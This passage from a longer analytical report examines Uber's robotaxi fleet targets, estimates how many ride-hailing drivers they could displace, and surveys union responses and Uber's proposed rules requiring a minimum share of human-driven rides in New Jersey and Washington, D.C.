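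At least four of the seven cities have a service without safety operators. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta are driverless, WeRide and Uber began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, and Zoox's vehicle in Las Vegas has no steering wheel or pedals, as Singh describes. When Khosrowshahi gave the count in August, he did not say which of the other cities have operators, so the number of cities is a poor guide to how soon drivers will lose work.

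Nuro began testing the Lucid cars with safety operators on public roads in the Bay Area and Houston in December 2025. It took almost a year to remove the operators, and then only in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, suburbs well south of San Francisco. The companies plan to test in more Bay Area cities in 2027. Their own employees will ride first, followed by paying passengers.

If the service opens where the cars have been tested, drivers in Silicon Valley will notice first, and San Francisco drivers may see little change for some time. The delay is short. In August Khosrowshahi put the launch in 2026, but the new date is still within the range Uber first gave in November 2025, which was 2026 or 2027.

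### Targets for the number of cars

On 4 November 2026 Khosrowshahi said that Uber expected to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of the year. The safest reading of its next target is that the fleet will pass 2,000 at some point in 2027. ABC Bourse, a French financial site, reported that he expected more than 2,000 "d'ici 2027", which usually means "by 2027", while Insider Monkey's headline was *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027*. Uber can't have meant 2,000 by the first day of 2027, since it expected only 700 at the end of 2026.

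These targets are a better guide to drivers' prospects than the number of cities, because they appear to exclude cars with safety operators. They are also small. Spread over 15 cities, 700 cars would average fewer than 50 per city. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in November, according to Gil, so Uber would end 2027 with about half as many driverless cars as Waymo had a year earlier.

That makes Uber's aim for 2029 look ambitious. In February 2026 the company said it intended to have the largest share of robotaxi trips in the world by then. If each car made 25 trips a day, near the bottom of the range Khosrowshahi gives for cars on Uber's app, 2,000 cars would provide 350,000 trips a week. Waymo was already providing about 500,000 a week in June 2026.

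Waymo is also growing. Its rides in California rose by 50% in the year to September 2026. If its total grew at that rate, it would be giving about 1.7 million rides a week by mid-2029. To match that, Uber would need about 9,600 cars, each making 25 trips a day, so it would have to increase its fleet almost fivefold in about a year and a half. Uber has ordered enough cars, but the carmakers would have to deliver them on time. It would need even more if Chinese robotaxi companies were giving more rides than Waymo by then, which is possible.

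### How small 2,000 cars are

Uber completed 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares that total with the number of trips robotaxis would make in a 90-day quarter at 25 trips a day each. It also compares Uber's 9.5 million drivers and couriers with the number of drivers whose work the robotaxis would do, based on Uber's estimate that one robotaxi does the work of about four drivers.

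| Robotaxis | Trips per quarter | Share of Uber's trips | Drivers' work replaced | Share of drivers and couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (expected by the end of 2026) | 1.6 million | 0.04% | 2,800 | 0.03% |
| 2,000 (expected in 2027) | 4.5 million | 0.11% | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| 120,000 (committed by partners) | 270 million | 6.6% | 480,000 | 5.1% |

All these shares would be higher for passenger drivers alone, because both totals include deliveries. Uber doesn't publish the split between rides and deliveries, but if, for illustration, half of the 4.1 billion trips were rides, 2,000 robotaxis would provide about 0.2% of rides and 120,000 would provide about 13%.

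The ratio of four drivers per robotaxi may also be too low for cars this busy. It fits a robotaxi that gives about 17.5 rides a day, as Waymo's did in California in mid-2025. At 25 rides a day, a car does about 113 hours of a human driver's work a week, as much as between five and six drivers working 20 hours each. At that rate, 120,000 cars would replace the work of about 680,000 people, or 7% of Uber's drivers and couriers.

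Uber's own growth matters more than either correction. According to secwatch.observer, third-quarter trips rose 16% from the year before, or by about 570 million, roughly twice what all 120,000 robotaxis would provide in a quarter. At that rate of growth, Uber would have to add about 250,000 robotaxis a year before the number of trips made by human drivers began to fall worldwide. If rides were half of all trips and grew equally fast, it would have to add about 125,000 a year before passenger drivers' trips began to fall.

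This is good evidence for Uber's claim that it will need drivers for years. It is much weaker evidence about any particular driver's future, since a good part of the growth comes from work that a driver in San Francisco can't do. Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber's low-cost products were growing worldwide, and outside the United States these are mostly rides on motorcycles and three-wheelers. Rides and deliveries are also growing much faster in what Uber calls sparse markets, where few people use the app so far, than in the dense markets where robotaxis are going.

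### Why one city can lose far more

In February 2026, robotaxis provided about 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide, but Waymo alone had about 16% of the market in San Francisco. The shares differ because Waymo runs all its cars in a few cities, while the world's ride-hailing trips are spread over thousands.

Uber's fleet could be just as concentrated. Suppose people in one city take a million rides a week, and demand grows by 10% a year, which adds 100,000 weekly rides in the first year. About 570 robotaxis, each making 25 trips a day, could provide all the extra rides. If robotaxi companies add fewer cars than that in the first year, drivers still gain trips. If they add 2,000, drivers lose 250,000 trips a week, a quarter of what they had, even though those cars provide about 0.1% of Uber's trips worldwide.

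The larger commitment, of 120,000 cars, would change many more cities. Uber has not said how it would distribute them, but if it divided them evenly among 28 cities, each would get nearly 4,300, more than Waymo's whole fleet in November 2026. Those cars would provide about 750,000 trips a week in each city, or three-quarters of the rides in the example. If Uber divided them among 100 cities, each would have 1,200 robotaxis, which would do the work of 4,800 drivers by Uber's ratio.

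The speed at which robotaxis arrive matters as much to drivers as the share of rides they eventually take. If robotaxis took 20% of a city's rides overnight, the market would have to grow by 25% before drivers had as many trips as before. At 10% a year, that would take more than two years, and many drivers would have left by then. If robotaxis took the same 20% over five years, with the same growth, drivers would have more trips at the end than at the start, although fewer than they would have had without robotaxis.

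Demand can grow quickly even where robotaxis are common. Krishnamurthy said in August that Uber's trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco had grown much faster than in the rest of the country, after the company put its insurance savings back into the California market. The growth may have protected drivers there from some of the competition. But Uber paid for this boost and may not be able to repeat it every year as more robotaxis arrive.

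### How long Uber expects to need drivers

In September 2025 Khosrowshahi said that Uber would need human drivers for another five to seven years, and that robotaxis would displace many of them in 10 to 15. In 2026, as Angelo reported in Fortune, he expected robots to provide most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years. In calendar years, the forecasts are:

- Uber still needs human drivers until at least 2030 to 2032.
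- Robotaxis displace many drivers by 2035 to 2040.
- Robots provide most trips by 2041 to 2046.

Khosrowshahi's forecasts are compatible, because many drivers can lose work long before robots provide half of all trips. The later date in the 2026 forecast therefore doesn't mean that he now expects robotaxis to arrive more slowly. The forecasts also don't show that he expects them sooner, even though Uber committed most of its $10 billion and raised its target for cities in the meantime. He has more clearly changed how he talks about the technology. In August 2026 he said that the industry had stopped asking whether robotaxis could offer a good service and now asked how widely and cheaply they could do so.

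Forecasts in this form also tend to shift later as time passes. If Khosrowshahi repeated "five to seven years" at the end of 2026, the period would run to between 2031 and 2033. Drivers can tell whether the predicted end of their work is getting closer by comparing the calendar years.

Uber's fleet targets give a rough way to test the forecasts. Going from 700 cars to 2,000 in a year means nearly tripling the fleet. If Uber continued at that rate after 2027, it would reach 120,000 cars in late 2031, about when Khosrowshahi's five to seven years end. If it only doubled the fleet each year, it would get there in late 2033. The later date is more plausible because tripling is much easier from 700 cars than from 40,000, but even that requires carmakers, regulators and lenders to keep pace.

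For robotaxis to provide most rides, Uber would need many more cars than its partners have committed. If rides are half of Uber's current trips, providing half of those rides would take about 456,000 robotaxis, each making 25 trips a day. If the number of rides doubled first, it would take about 910,000. Uber could reach the larger number by 2042 if its fleet grew by about 50% a year from 2,000 cars at the end of 2027. Waymo's California rides grew at that rate in the latest year. The forecast of 15 to 20 years is therefore believable, though few businesses have grown that fast for 15 years.

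Even if the most reassuring of these forecasts is right and Uber still needs drivers in 2032, it could need far fewer hours from them. In the earlier example of a hybrid network, 100 robotaxis cut drivers' hours by 75%, yet the city still needed 200 drivers at its busiest times. Khosrowshahi could be right about the five to seven years even if many full-time drivers in San Francisco could no longer make a living.

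He also has reasons to make the near future sound good. Investors want to hear that Uber won't fall behind Waymo, and drivers need some confidence in the work to keep buying cars for it. The launch dates and fleet targets are more reliable than the forecast for the 2040s because investors can check them at the next set of results, although Uber warns on its calls that actual results may differ materially.

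### What could bring the dates forward or push them back

Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in February 2025 that the savings from robotaxis were still a long way off (Fortune, 2025). He said Uber was building partnerships in the hope of growing quickly once the technology, regulators and customers were ready.

The technology has moved fastest since then. In the week before Uber's August call, Nvidia released Alpamayo, a driving model with open weights that other companies can download and build on. Wayve received a permit in Britain, and Zoox won approval to expand its service. If many developers can soon offer a working driving system, Uber will have more cars to choose from and depend less on any one supplier. Cheaper cars or a shortage of human drivers could also bring the dates forward.

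Regulators could delay the arrival of robotaxis. Khosrowshahi told investors that officials had real concerns about jobs, safety and congestion. He mentioned how robotaxis behave near school buses and emergency vehicles, and when a power failure puts out the traffic lights. Washington DC also has to be sure that they won't block a presidential motorcade. He argued that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get rules that last, and compared robotaxis with data centres, where he thought AI companies had provoked a public backlash by moving too quickly.

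A slower pace might suit Uber. Khosrowshahi said in the same call that robotaxis would spread more slowly than AI had spread in internet search, and that this gave Uber time to develop its other partners. Waymo already has thousands of cars and doesn't need that time. Uber may sincerely want careful regulation, but it also gains if its largest competitor has to wait.

Performance on the road could also delay the dates. Khosrowshahi said self-driving vehicles were still somewhat slower than human drivers. A slower car completes fewer trips a day and earns less, which makes it harder to justify buying more. The average of 25 trips a day may also fall as robotaxis spread from city centres to places with fewer passengers. At 15 trips a day, 2,000 cars would provide 2.7 million trips a quarter instead of 4.5 million.

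Waymo's plans could hold back Uber's fleet without helping drivers. Khosrowshahi expects Waymo's cars to stay on Uber in Austin and Atlanta during 2027, but they may leave once Waymo's own app opens there in January 2028. The two cities had several hundred Waymo cars in 2026, which may be a large part of the 700 robotaxis Uber expected by the end of that year. If those cars left the app, Uber would fall behind on its targets, but they would still pick up the same passengers. A driver in Austin needs to know when robotaxis will become common in the city, but Uber's schedule covers only those on its own app.

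## How drivers and unions have responded

Michele Dottin, a ride-hailing driver from Brooklyn with 11 years' experience, spoke out in January 2026 against a plan to allow driverless taxis in New York State. Dottin said that few other jobs let an independent contractor earn a decent living, and that even one robotaxi would hurt drivers (Galindo, *Rideshare drivers raise concerns over robo-taxi proposal*, 2026).

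Governor Kathy Hochul's plan left out New York City. It would have let towns and cities elsewhere opt in to trials, with a $1 million fee for each participating company, according to Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). But Bhairavi Desai, executive director of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, predicted that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city looking for it. Desai also doubted that Waymo would settle for a few cars in Rochester when most of the jobs were in the city. The alliance represents more than 20,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*.

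Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February, saying through a spokesperson that it lacked support. Unions and lawmakers had objected, but Jack O'Donnell, a political strategist, told Streetsblog it was surprising that they had made Hochul give in so early in the budget talks. New York City's own trial of eight Waymo cars with specialists at the wheel expired on 31 March. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has shown no eagerness to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). In June, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributed the company's continued absence to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.

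### Why some unions work with Uber

Hochul's decision also helped Uber by keeping Waymo further from one of the world's biggest ride-hailing markets. Manny Pastreich, president of the New York service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that Uber and labour had sometimes ended up on the same side and that the pressure had helped to delay robotaxis, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. But he doesn't expect this to last. When Uber opposes a launch "for their own strategic reason", he said, the union will accept the help without depending on it, as Sheera reported.

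32BJ can cooperate with Uber on robotaxis while opposing it on pay. 32BJ and the International Association of Machinists both back the new drivers' union in Massachusetts, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. If Uber changed sides on robotaxis, 32BJ would lose a lobbying partner but would still have the drivers it helped organise.

Uber needs labour's goodwill for its own robotaxis too. Harry Hartfield, its director of self-driving and AI policy, said Uber would not succeed with them in Chicago, Boston or New York City unless it dealt with the "tough issues", according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). Jobs are one of those issues, so Uber has asked some governments to require human drivers on any network that offers robotaxis. Unions can also quote Uber's white paper, which predicts that robotaxis will do the most harm to the drivers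 who rely most on flexible work, as Gizmodo's *Uber, Fearing Getting Uber-ed, Finally Sides With Driver Unions* points out.

Unions have good reason to be cautious about Uber. The company repeatedly challenged laws meant to give Seattle drivers bargaining rights, and spent $59 million fighting California rules that would have entitled drivers to the minimum wage, according to Sheera. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, has admitted that its new interest in protecting workers may seem ironic, but says the company has changed and has made dozens of agreements with labour groups.

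Uber and the Machinists union set up the Independent Drivers Guild in New York in 2016, under one of Uber's oldest labour agreements. The guild was meant to help drivers, including those appealing against deactivation, or loss of access to the app. Fortune (2016) reported that the guild could not bargain collectively and that the Machinists had agreed not to try to unionise drivers or encourage them to strike. Streetsblog still described the guild as an "Uber-supported group" in 2026.

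Even so, the guild supports a bill that would ban robotaxis throughout New York State, including any Uber might run. For now the bill would hurt Waymo more than Uber. The guild and Uber are likely to disagree once Uber has cars ready for New York.

The New York Taxi Workers Alliance has a more distant relationship with Uber. Nessen (2026) reports in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* that Desai has said Uber's business model threatens drivers' working conditions and that robotaxis threaten the job itself. Still, in October 2026, after four yellow-cab drivers had died on the job that summer, the alliance joined Uber and MarbleGate, a hedge fund that owns more than 2,000 taxi licences, in asking for a public health fund for drivers.

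That letter was about healthcare, not robotaxis. Much of the money would come from an existing 50-cent surcharge on yellow-cab rides, which raises about $24 million a year for public transport, as Nessen and Khalifeh reported in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026). Supporting the proposal therefore costs Uber little. Desai benefited by being able to show the governor and the mayor that two large companies were no longer obstacles.

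Other unions have less to gain from an alliance with Uber. The Teamsters, best known for representing lorry drivers, want a human operator in every self-driving vehicle. This requirement would stop Uber's driverless rides as well as Waymo's. In Washington DC, Bill Davis of Teamsters Local 639 opposed a bill that would have limited the number of robotaxis and taxed them 15 cents a mile, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Davis said the companies were trying to get cities to change their laws at the expense of professional drivers. A union that rejects robotaxis even with a cap and a tax is unlikely to accept a hybrid network.

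Distrust is another obstacle. Steinhorn (2026), in *Uber's About-Face*, draws on experience as an Uber employee to argue that the company is buying time to catch up with Waymo. The article also cites Alison Taylor, a professor of corporate ethics at New York University, who thinks Uber's history makes cooperation with unions difficult. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose". It also doesn't help that, at about the time the newspaper reported on Uber's work with American unions, the company began offering robotaxi rides in London, as Tech Brew's *Uber's long road to robotaxis* noted. The London service started with 15 Wayve cars.

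### Reactions to the $10 billion plan

Drivers and unions have said much more about robotaxis in general than about Uber's $10 billion plan. Their campaigns mainly target Waymo. A coalition in Boston calls itself Labor United Against Waymo, and Drivers Union Oregon has a campaign page titled *2026 Sept Drivers Say Waymo Hell No* (2026).

Waymo is an easier target than Uber because it already has thousands of cars on the road, while most of Uber's are still to come. Unions can ask a city council or state legislature to stop a robotaxi launch, but those bodies have little say over whether Uber buys shares in Rivian or orders cars from Lucid.

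Concentrating on Waymo carries a risk for drivers. If unions delayed Waymo until Uber's cars were ready and then accepted a hybrid network, drivers could face just as many robotaxis on Uber's app a few years later.

### What drivers' groups want

Drivers' groups want different things, and some make more than one demand.

| Demand | Examples of groups making it |
|---|---|
| No driverless service | Independent Drivers Guild; Drivers Union Oregon |
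| A safety operator in every car | Teamsters; the Drivers Union near Seattle |
| Limits on where robotaxis work or how many there are | Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union |
| Money for drivers who lose work | Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union; GMB in Britain |
| Bargaining or consultation rights | App Drivers Union in Massachusetts; GMB |

**No driverless service.** Brendan Sexton, president of the Independent Drivers Guild, said that drivers' pay had fallen where robotaxis launched. He also pointed out that Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power failure in December 2025.

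Some groups want robotaxis halted until companies and regulators answer their questions. In San Francisco, the California Gig Workers Union rallied on 2 March 2026 with Teamsters, firefighters and city workers. They wanted Waymo off the roads until it had addressed their safety concerns, and they asked for public safety data and a say for workers in planning. Local governments had no procedure for ordering the cars off the road in an emergency, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. In May, a coalition of Philadelphia drivers, unions, religious leaders and council members asked Pennsylvania's transport department to stop Waymo there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Activists and City Council want Waymo stopped in Philadelphia* (2026).

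The best argument against a ban is that robotaxis may prevent injuries. A team at Hunter College in New York, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. After Waymo pointed out serious flaws, the team withdrew the report. In the revised version, the team found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to Nessen. Schwartz is a prominent sceptic, which makes the correction more convincing. But Waymo had never run a driverless service in New York, so differences between cities may explain part of the gap.

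Crash figures also don't cover some of what worries unions. A stalled robotaxi could cause a death by delaying an ambulance, even if it hits no one. Theresa Rutherford, president of the public workers' union SEIU 1021, said Waymo cars had blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. That is a strong reason to give cities the power to clear the roads in an emergency, though it does less to justify banning the cars altogether.

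A ban would also deny robotaxis to people who have few other ways to travel, which is why disability advocates and business groups questioned Hochul's withdrawal. The Active Transportation Alliance, a Chicago group that promotes walking, cycling and public transport, thinks robotaxis could help on the city's South and West sides, where trains and buses are sparse, but it also worries about traffic.

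**Some unions want a safety operator in every self-driving car.** Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, told Congress in July 2025 that self-driving vehicles threatened both road safety and good jobs. The union wants a national rule requiring an operator who meets federal standards for commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025). The Drivers Union in Tukwila, near Seattle, opposes any robotaxi on public roads without a safety operator. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters (2025) demanded that lawmakers pass a bill requiring operators and reject a rival bill backed by Waymo.

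Drivers say people can handle emergencies that software can't. Chiem Klot, who had driven for Uber for nine years, once took a passenger with a piece of metal in his neck to the emergency room, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Hector Castellanos of the California Gig Workers Union said drivers know what to do when traffic lights fail.

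Minneapolis came close to adopting this rule. Four council members proposed that each self-driving car carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, who could immediately take over the steering and brakes. Adam Lane, Waymo's policy manager, called the proposal a "de facto ban", Rogelberg reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring* (2026).

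The costs support Lane's description. At the earlier estimate of $320 a day, an operator adds $12.80 to the cost of each trip if the car makes 25 trips a day. That is nearly as much as the $14 a driver would receive for a $20 ride, and the company would also have to pay for the car, so it would do better to use an ordinary driver.

If a company ran the cars anyway, the rule would preserve almost all the paid work. A car running 16 hours a day would need an operator for 112 hours a week, while human drivers would need 113 hours to provide the same number of rides. Operators would not have to pay for a car, but they would lose the freedom to choose their hours unless the company offered it. But few companies would run a service on those terms, so the rule would protect drivers mainly by keeping robotaxis away.

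Having an operator does not guarantee safety either, since the one in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was looking at a phone. Klot's example is more persuasive because a person in the car can help a sick passenger even if the driving system works perfectly.

In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, criticises the Teamsters for abandoning their own tradition. He recalls that the early union represented drivers of horse-drawn vehicles, and that it retrained them and recruited car drivers when motor vehicles arrived. Dalton was writing about a lawsuit over driverless lorries in California, but his argument also applies to robotaxis. Its weakness is that motor vehicles still needed drivers, while a driverless taxi service removes the driving jobs the union represents, even if it creates others, such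 as cleaning and repair.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants a cap on robotaxis, a ban on their pickups at the city's airport, and more data from the companies. It also wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund training, grants and other help for drivers who lose work. Liza Ramsey of the union told the city council that companies that profit from replacing workers should help pay for what those workers do next, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

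The fee would raise a modest amount per driver. A robotaxi making 25 trips a day would generate about $4,600 to $9,100 a year in fees. Uber estimates that one robotaxi does the work of four drivers, so each driver's share would be about $1,100 to $2,300. An American driver working 20 hours a week grosses about $25,000 a year at the average hourly rate, so the fee would replace between 4% and 9% of that. It could pay for a short course or help with a few bills, but it would not make up for years of lost income.

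Ramsey's union has no combined figures to show that members' incomes have fallen, only their accounts and screenshots. Ramsey accepts that fuel, insurance and repair costs could also be responsible. Georgia law broadly permits self-driving cars, so the city can't grant some of the demands without the state. Uber supports planning for displaced drivers, and Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund.

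In Britain, the GMB, a general trade union, made similar demands at its June 2026 conference, where delegates called for a levy on self-driving vehicle operators to support workers who lose their jobs. Ali Haydor, a private-hire driver and delegate, said workers shouldn't bear all the risks while companies took all the rewards, Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* reported.

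Conference attendees heard that 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs were at risk, the figure used in the headline. That number far overstates the immediate losses. By Uber's ratio, the 15 cars it launched in London would do the work of about 60 drivers.

**Bargaining rights.** In Massachusetts, the App Drivers Union became the first certified union of ride-hailing drivers in the United States on 26 May 2026. It could eventually represent nearly 70,000 people, according to *Uber drivers in Massachusetts just pulled off the biggest labor win* (Willingham, 2026). Voters made this possible in 2024 by approving a measure that lets drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors. To form a union, organisers needed signatures from at least a quarter of active drivers.

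Many drivers joined the union because of low pay, rising costs and sudden deactivations. Jean Fredo, who had driven for Uber for more than seven years, said he was always afraid of losing access to the app. Organisers also see the union as a way to respond to robotaxis. Julie Blust of the App Drivers Union said Massachusetts drivers had heard from colleagues in California that pay was falling. She said they could now "speak with one voice".

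The union can negotiate with Uber and Lyft but not with Waymo, which doesn't use their drivers. If negotiations make human drivers more expensive, passengers may switch to Waymo where it is allowed to operate. Uber might also buy more robotaxis, as in Castro and Frazelle's model. The union could reduce the risk from Uber's robotaxis by negotiating over which cars get trips first as well as over pay, since a higher rate does little for drivers who get no trips. Uber promised to work with the union but said flexibility must remain the basis of any progress.

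Drivers elsewhere are gaining similar rights. California passed a comparable law in October 2025, and unions promoted legislation in Illinois in spring 2026 that allows drivers to organise. The GMB wants a legal right to consultation before employers transfer workers' tasks to automated systems. That wording would most clearly protect employees, so private-hire drivers would need the law to cover platforms as well.

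### Drivers who are less worried

Some drivers think other problems matter more than robotaxis. Only a third of respondents to an informal poll by the website The Rideshare Guy said they were worried about their livelihoods. The website's *What Drivers Really Think About AVs* advises drivers to treat driving as a business, know the cost of each mile and choose the best times and places to work. This can help an individual driver, but it works less well if every driver does it. If robotaxis fill the quiet hours and all the drivers move to the busy ones, each driver will get fewer trips.

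Khosrowshahi says that drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money". He told the business magazine Fast Company in June 2026 that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in both cities, partly to protect the earnings of those already there. This could help existing drivers without removing any of them from the app, but it would shut out people who would otherwise have started driving.

His account and the Atlanta union's complaint could both be true. Gridwise found no fall in hourly pay in either city at the end of 2025, but its figures leave out drivers' costs. If the cost of petrol, repairs and insurance rose by more than gross pay, drivers would take home less.

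The researcher Tunca also thinks ride-hailing with human drivers is more resilient than many drivers fear. When Uber needs more cars, it can attract drivers by taking a smaller commission instead of spending heavily on vehicles, according to WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026). Uber and Lyft's share of fares in San Francisco fell, which fits this argument. But Tunca assumes that Uber isn't using its own capital to buy cars, so the argument becomes less reassuring as Uber spends more of the $10 billion on robotaxis.

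### What unions have delayed

Unions have had the most success in states where companies need a new law before they can launch robotaxis. Axios reports that union leaders are successfully fighting such legislation in many states, and that bills have failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois. New York brings the total to eight. The Financial Times, as summarised by HRD, counted roughly half a dozen stalled bills and said labour concerns were largely responsible.

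Unions had help in achieving this. Local officials had their own worries about safety and traffic, the taxi lobby opposed Waymo in New York, and Uber has lobbied for slower launches. Public opinion also helped. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

In Illinois, State Representative Kam Buckner proposed a pilot with a limited number of cars, but the bill was still in the House Rules Committee in mid-November, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). Genie Kastrup of the App Drivers Union said drivers "are not labor costs to be automated away". The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), to which 32BJ belongs, estimates that each robotaxi replaces about four jobs. Uber gives the same ratio but counts drivers, mostly part-time, rather than jobs.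 Waymo says it is holding productive talks with organised labour and would create hundreds of full-time jobs. Its employees and contractors have been driving its cars around Chicago since February to map the streets.

In Massachusetts, where state rules still required a licensed operator in May 2026, unions are trying to keep driverless services out. Labor United Against Waymo has backed a Boston ordinance that would order a study of the effects on jobs and create an advisory board (Boston 25 News, *Coalition of unions, councilors fight against driverless cars in Boston*). In October, drivers' unions rallied in neighbouring Cambridge, and several groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

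The Minneapolis City Council approved the rule requiring a human monitor, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. The council failed to override the veto in a 7–5 vote on 15 October, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that the rule's supporters plan to try again.

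Unions have had much less influence where robotaxis are already legal, as they are in about half the country, so the drivers who face the most robotaxis have the least power to keep more out. Five months after the San Francisco rally, California approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. In Chicago and Boston, delay protects drivers' trips for now but also gives Uber more time to prepare its own cars.

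## The law Uber wants: a minimum share of human-driven rides

Uber has also asked American lawmakers for a human-share rule, a law requiring human drivers to provide a minimum share of rides on any platform that offers robotaxis. In New Jersey, an Uber lobbyist circulated draft language that set the minimum at 85% for three years. In Washington, D.C., Uber asked for a looser guarantee that riders could always choose a human driver. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that either proposal had become law.

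### New Jersey's 85% draft

Wired obtained the New Jersey documents and reported on them in July 2026. The 85% language was not in the bill then before the state legislature, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), but it could have kept standalone robotaxi apps out of the state.

The New Jersey Legislature's bill, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), would set up a pilot programme for fully autonomous vehicles. The pilot would last three years, with a safety operator in the driver's seat who could take over at any time (Queally, *Driverless cars in New Jersey*, 2026). Uber's draft instead deals with how many rides take place in cars other than robotaxis.

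Waymo has warned that having to put a human in every car for three years could delay its launch until 2028, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The transport newsletter Ride AI describes a less rigid requirement that would let a company start a driverless commercial service after 50,000 miles of supervised testing in the state.

The bill has moved slowly. FastDemocracy's *S 1677* (2026) shows that it went to the Senate's budget committee on 11 May, and FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026) shows that the Assembly's version reached the appropriations committee on 1 June. In July, Ride AI expected a vote later in the year, but neither chamber appears to have held one by early December. A version in the previous session stalled over industry and safety concerns, according to Route Fifty's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026). If this one stalls too, Uber will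 need to get its rule into another bill.

### What an 85% rule would allow

If human drivers must provide at least 85% of a platform's rides, the limit on the rest is:

Maximum driverless rides = human-driven rides × 15 ÷ 85

Under the minimum, a platform with 100,000 human-driven rides a week could add about 17,600 driverless ones. Roughly 100 robotaxis making 25 trips a day each could provide them. A driverless-only network couldn't offer any rides, because it would have no human-driven rides to meet the minimum.

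The table applies the formula to three imaginary platforms in the same state.

| Platform | Human-driven rides per week | Driverless rides allowed | Robotaxis needed at 25 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hybrid network | 700,000 | 123,500 | 706 |
| Smaller hybrid network | 300,000 | 52,900 | 303 |
| Driverless-only network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company with the most human drivers gets the largest robotaxi allowance, which in most of the United States would be Uber.

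Waymo could comply by recruiting drivers, but it would need a lot of them. If it ran 100 robotaxis on its own app, they would give 12,250 rides a week at 17.5 rides per car per day, the rate for its cars in California in mid-2025. Waymo would then also have to arrange about 69,400 human-driven rides a week. At the national average of about 1.55 trips an hour, that would take some 2,200 drivers working 20 hours a week. Putting the 100 cars on Uber or Lyft would be much easier.

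That option depends on the law's wording. eWeek describes a minimum share for each platform, while HRD, summarising the Financial Times, describes one for each robotaxi operator. If regulators counted by operator, Uber's human drivers might not count towards Waymo's minimum, even if Waymo's cars were on Uber's app.

The amount of work an 85% share gives drivers depends on the platform's total number of rides. If the total stayed at 100,000 rides a week, robotaxis could take 15,000, leaving drivers with 85,000. The total would have to grow by about 5.6% a year for three years to bring drivers back to 100,000.

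Even so, the rule would protect far more work for drivers than a hybrid network alone. In the earlier example of a city with 3,200 car-hours of work a day, 100 robotaxis left drivers with 800 hours. If hours were split the same way as rides, an 85% rule would leave drivers with 2,720 hours and allow only 20 robotaxis.

A minimum share applied statewide could protect drivers much less in particular places. Suppose a platform provides a million rides a week across New Jersey, 200,000 of them in and around Jersey City, where Waymo has been mapping the streets. The platform could put all 150,000 of its permitted driverless rides there and still comply, leaving local drivers only 50,000 rides, a quarter of the area's total. Applying the share city by city would prevent this.

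### The right to a human driver in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test self-driving cars only with an operator inside. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transport committee, introduced a bill to permit driverless commercial services. The bill included a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee, a limit of 200 vehicles per fleet and a ban on paid rides until 2028, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026).

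Uber opposed the bill. Correoso, its policy chief, told a Council roundtable that the law should guarantee consumers the option of "an Uber that's driven by a human", as The Next Web reported.

A right to choose a human driver would protect much less work than a minimum share. Suppose an app offers a robotaxi in three minutes for $15 or a human driver in 15 minutes for $22. Most riders would take the robotaxi. The right could still severely affect Waymo, because if every app had to offer a human driver, Waymo couldn't launch its own app without recruiting some. If the law only required human drivers to be available somewhere in the city, Uber and Lyft would already meet the requirement and the law would have no effect.

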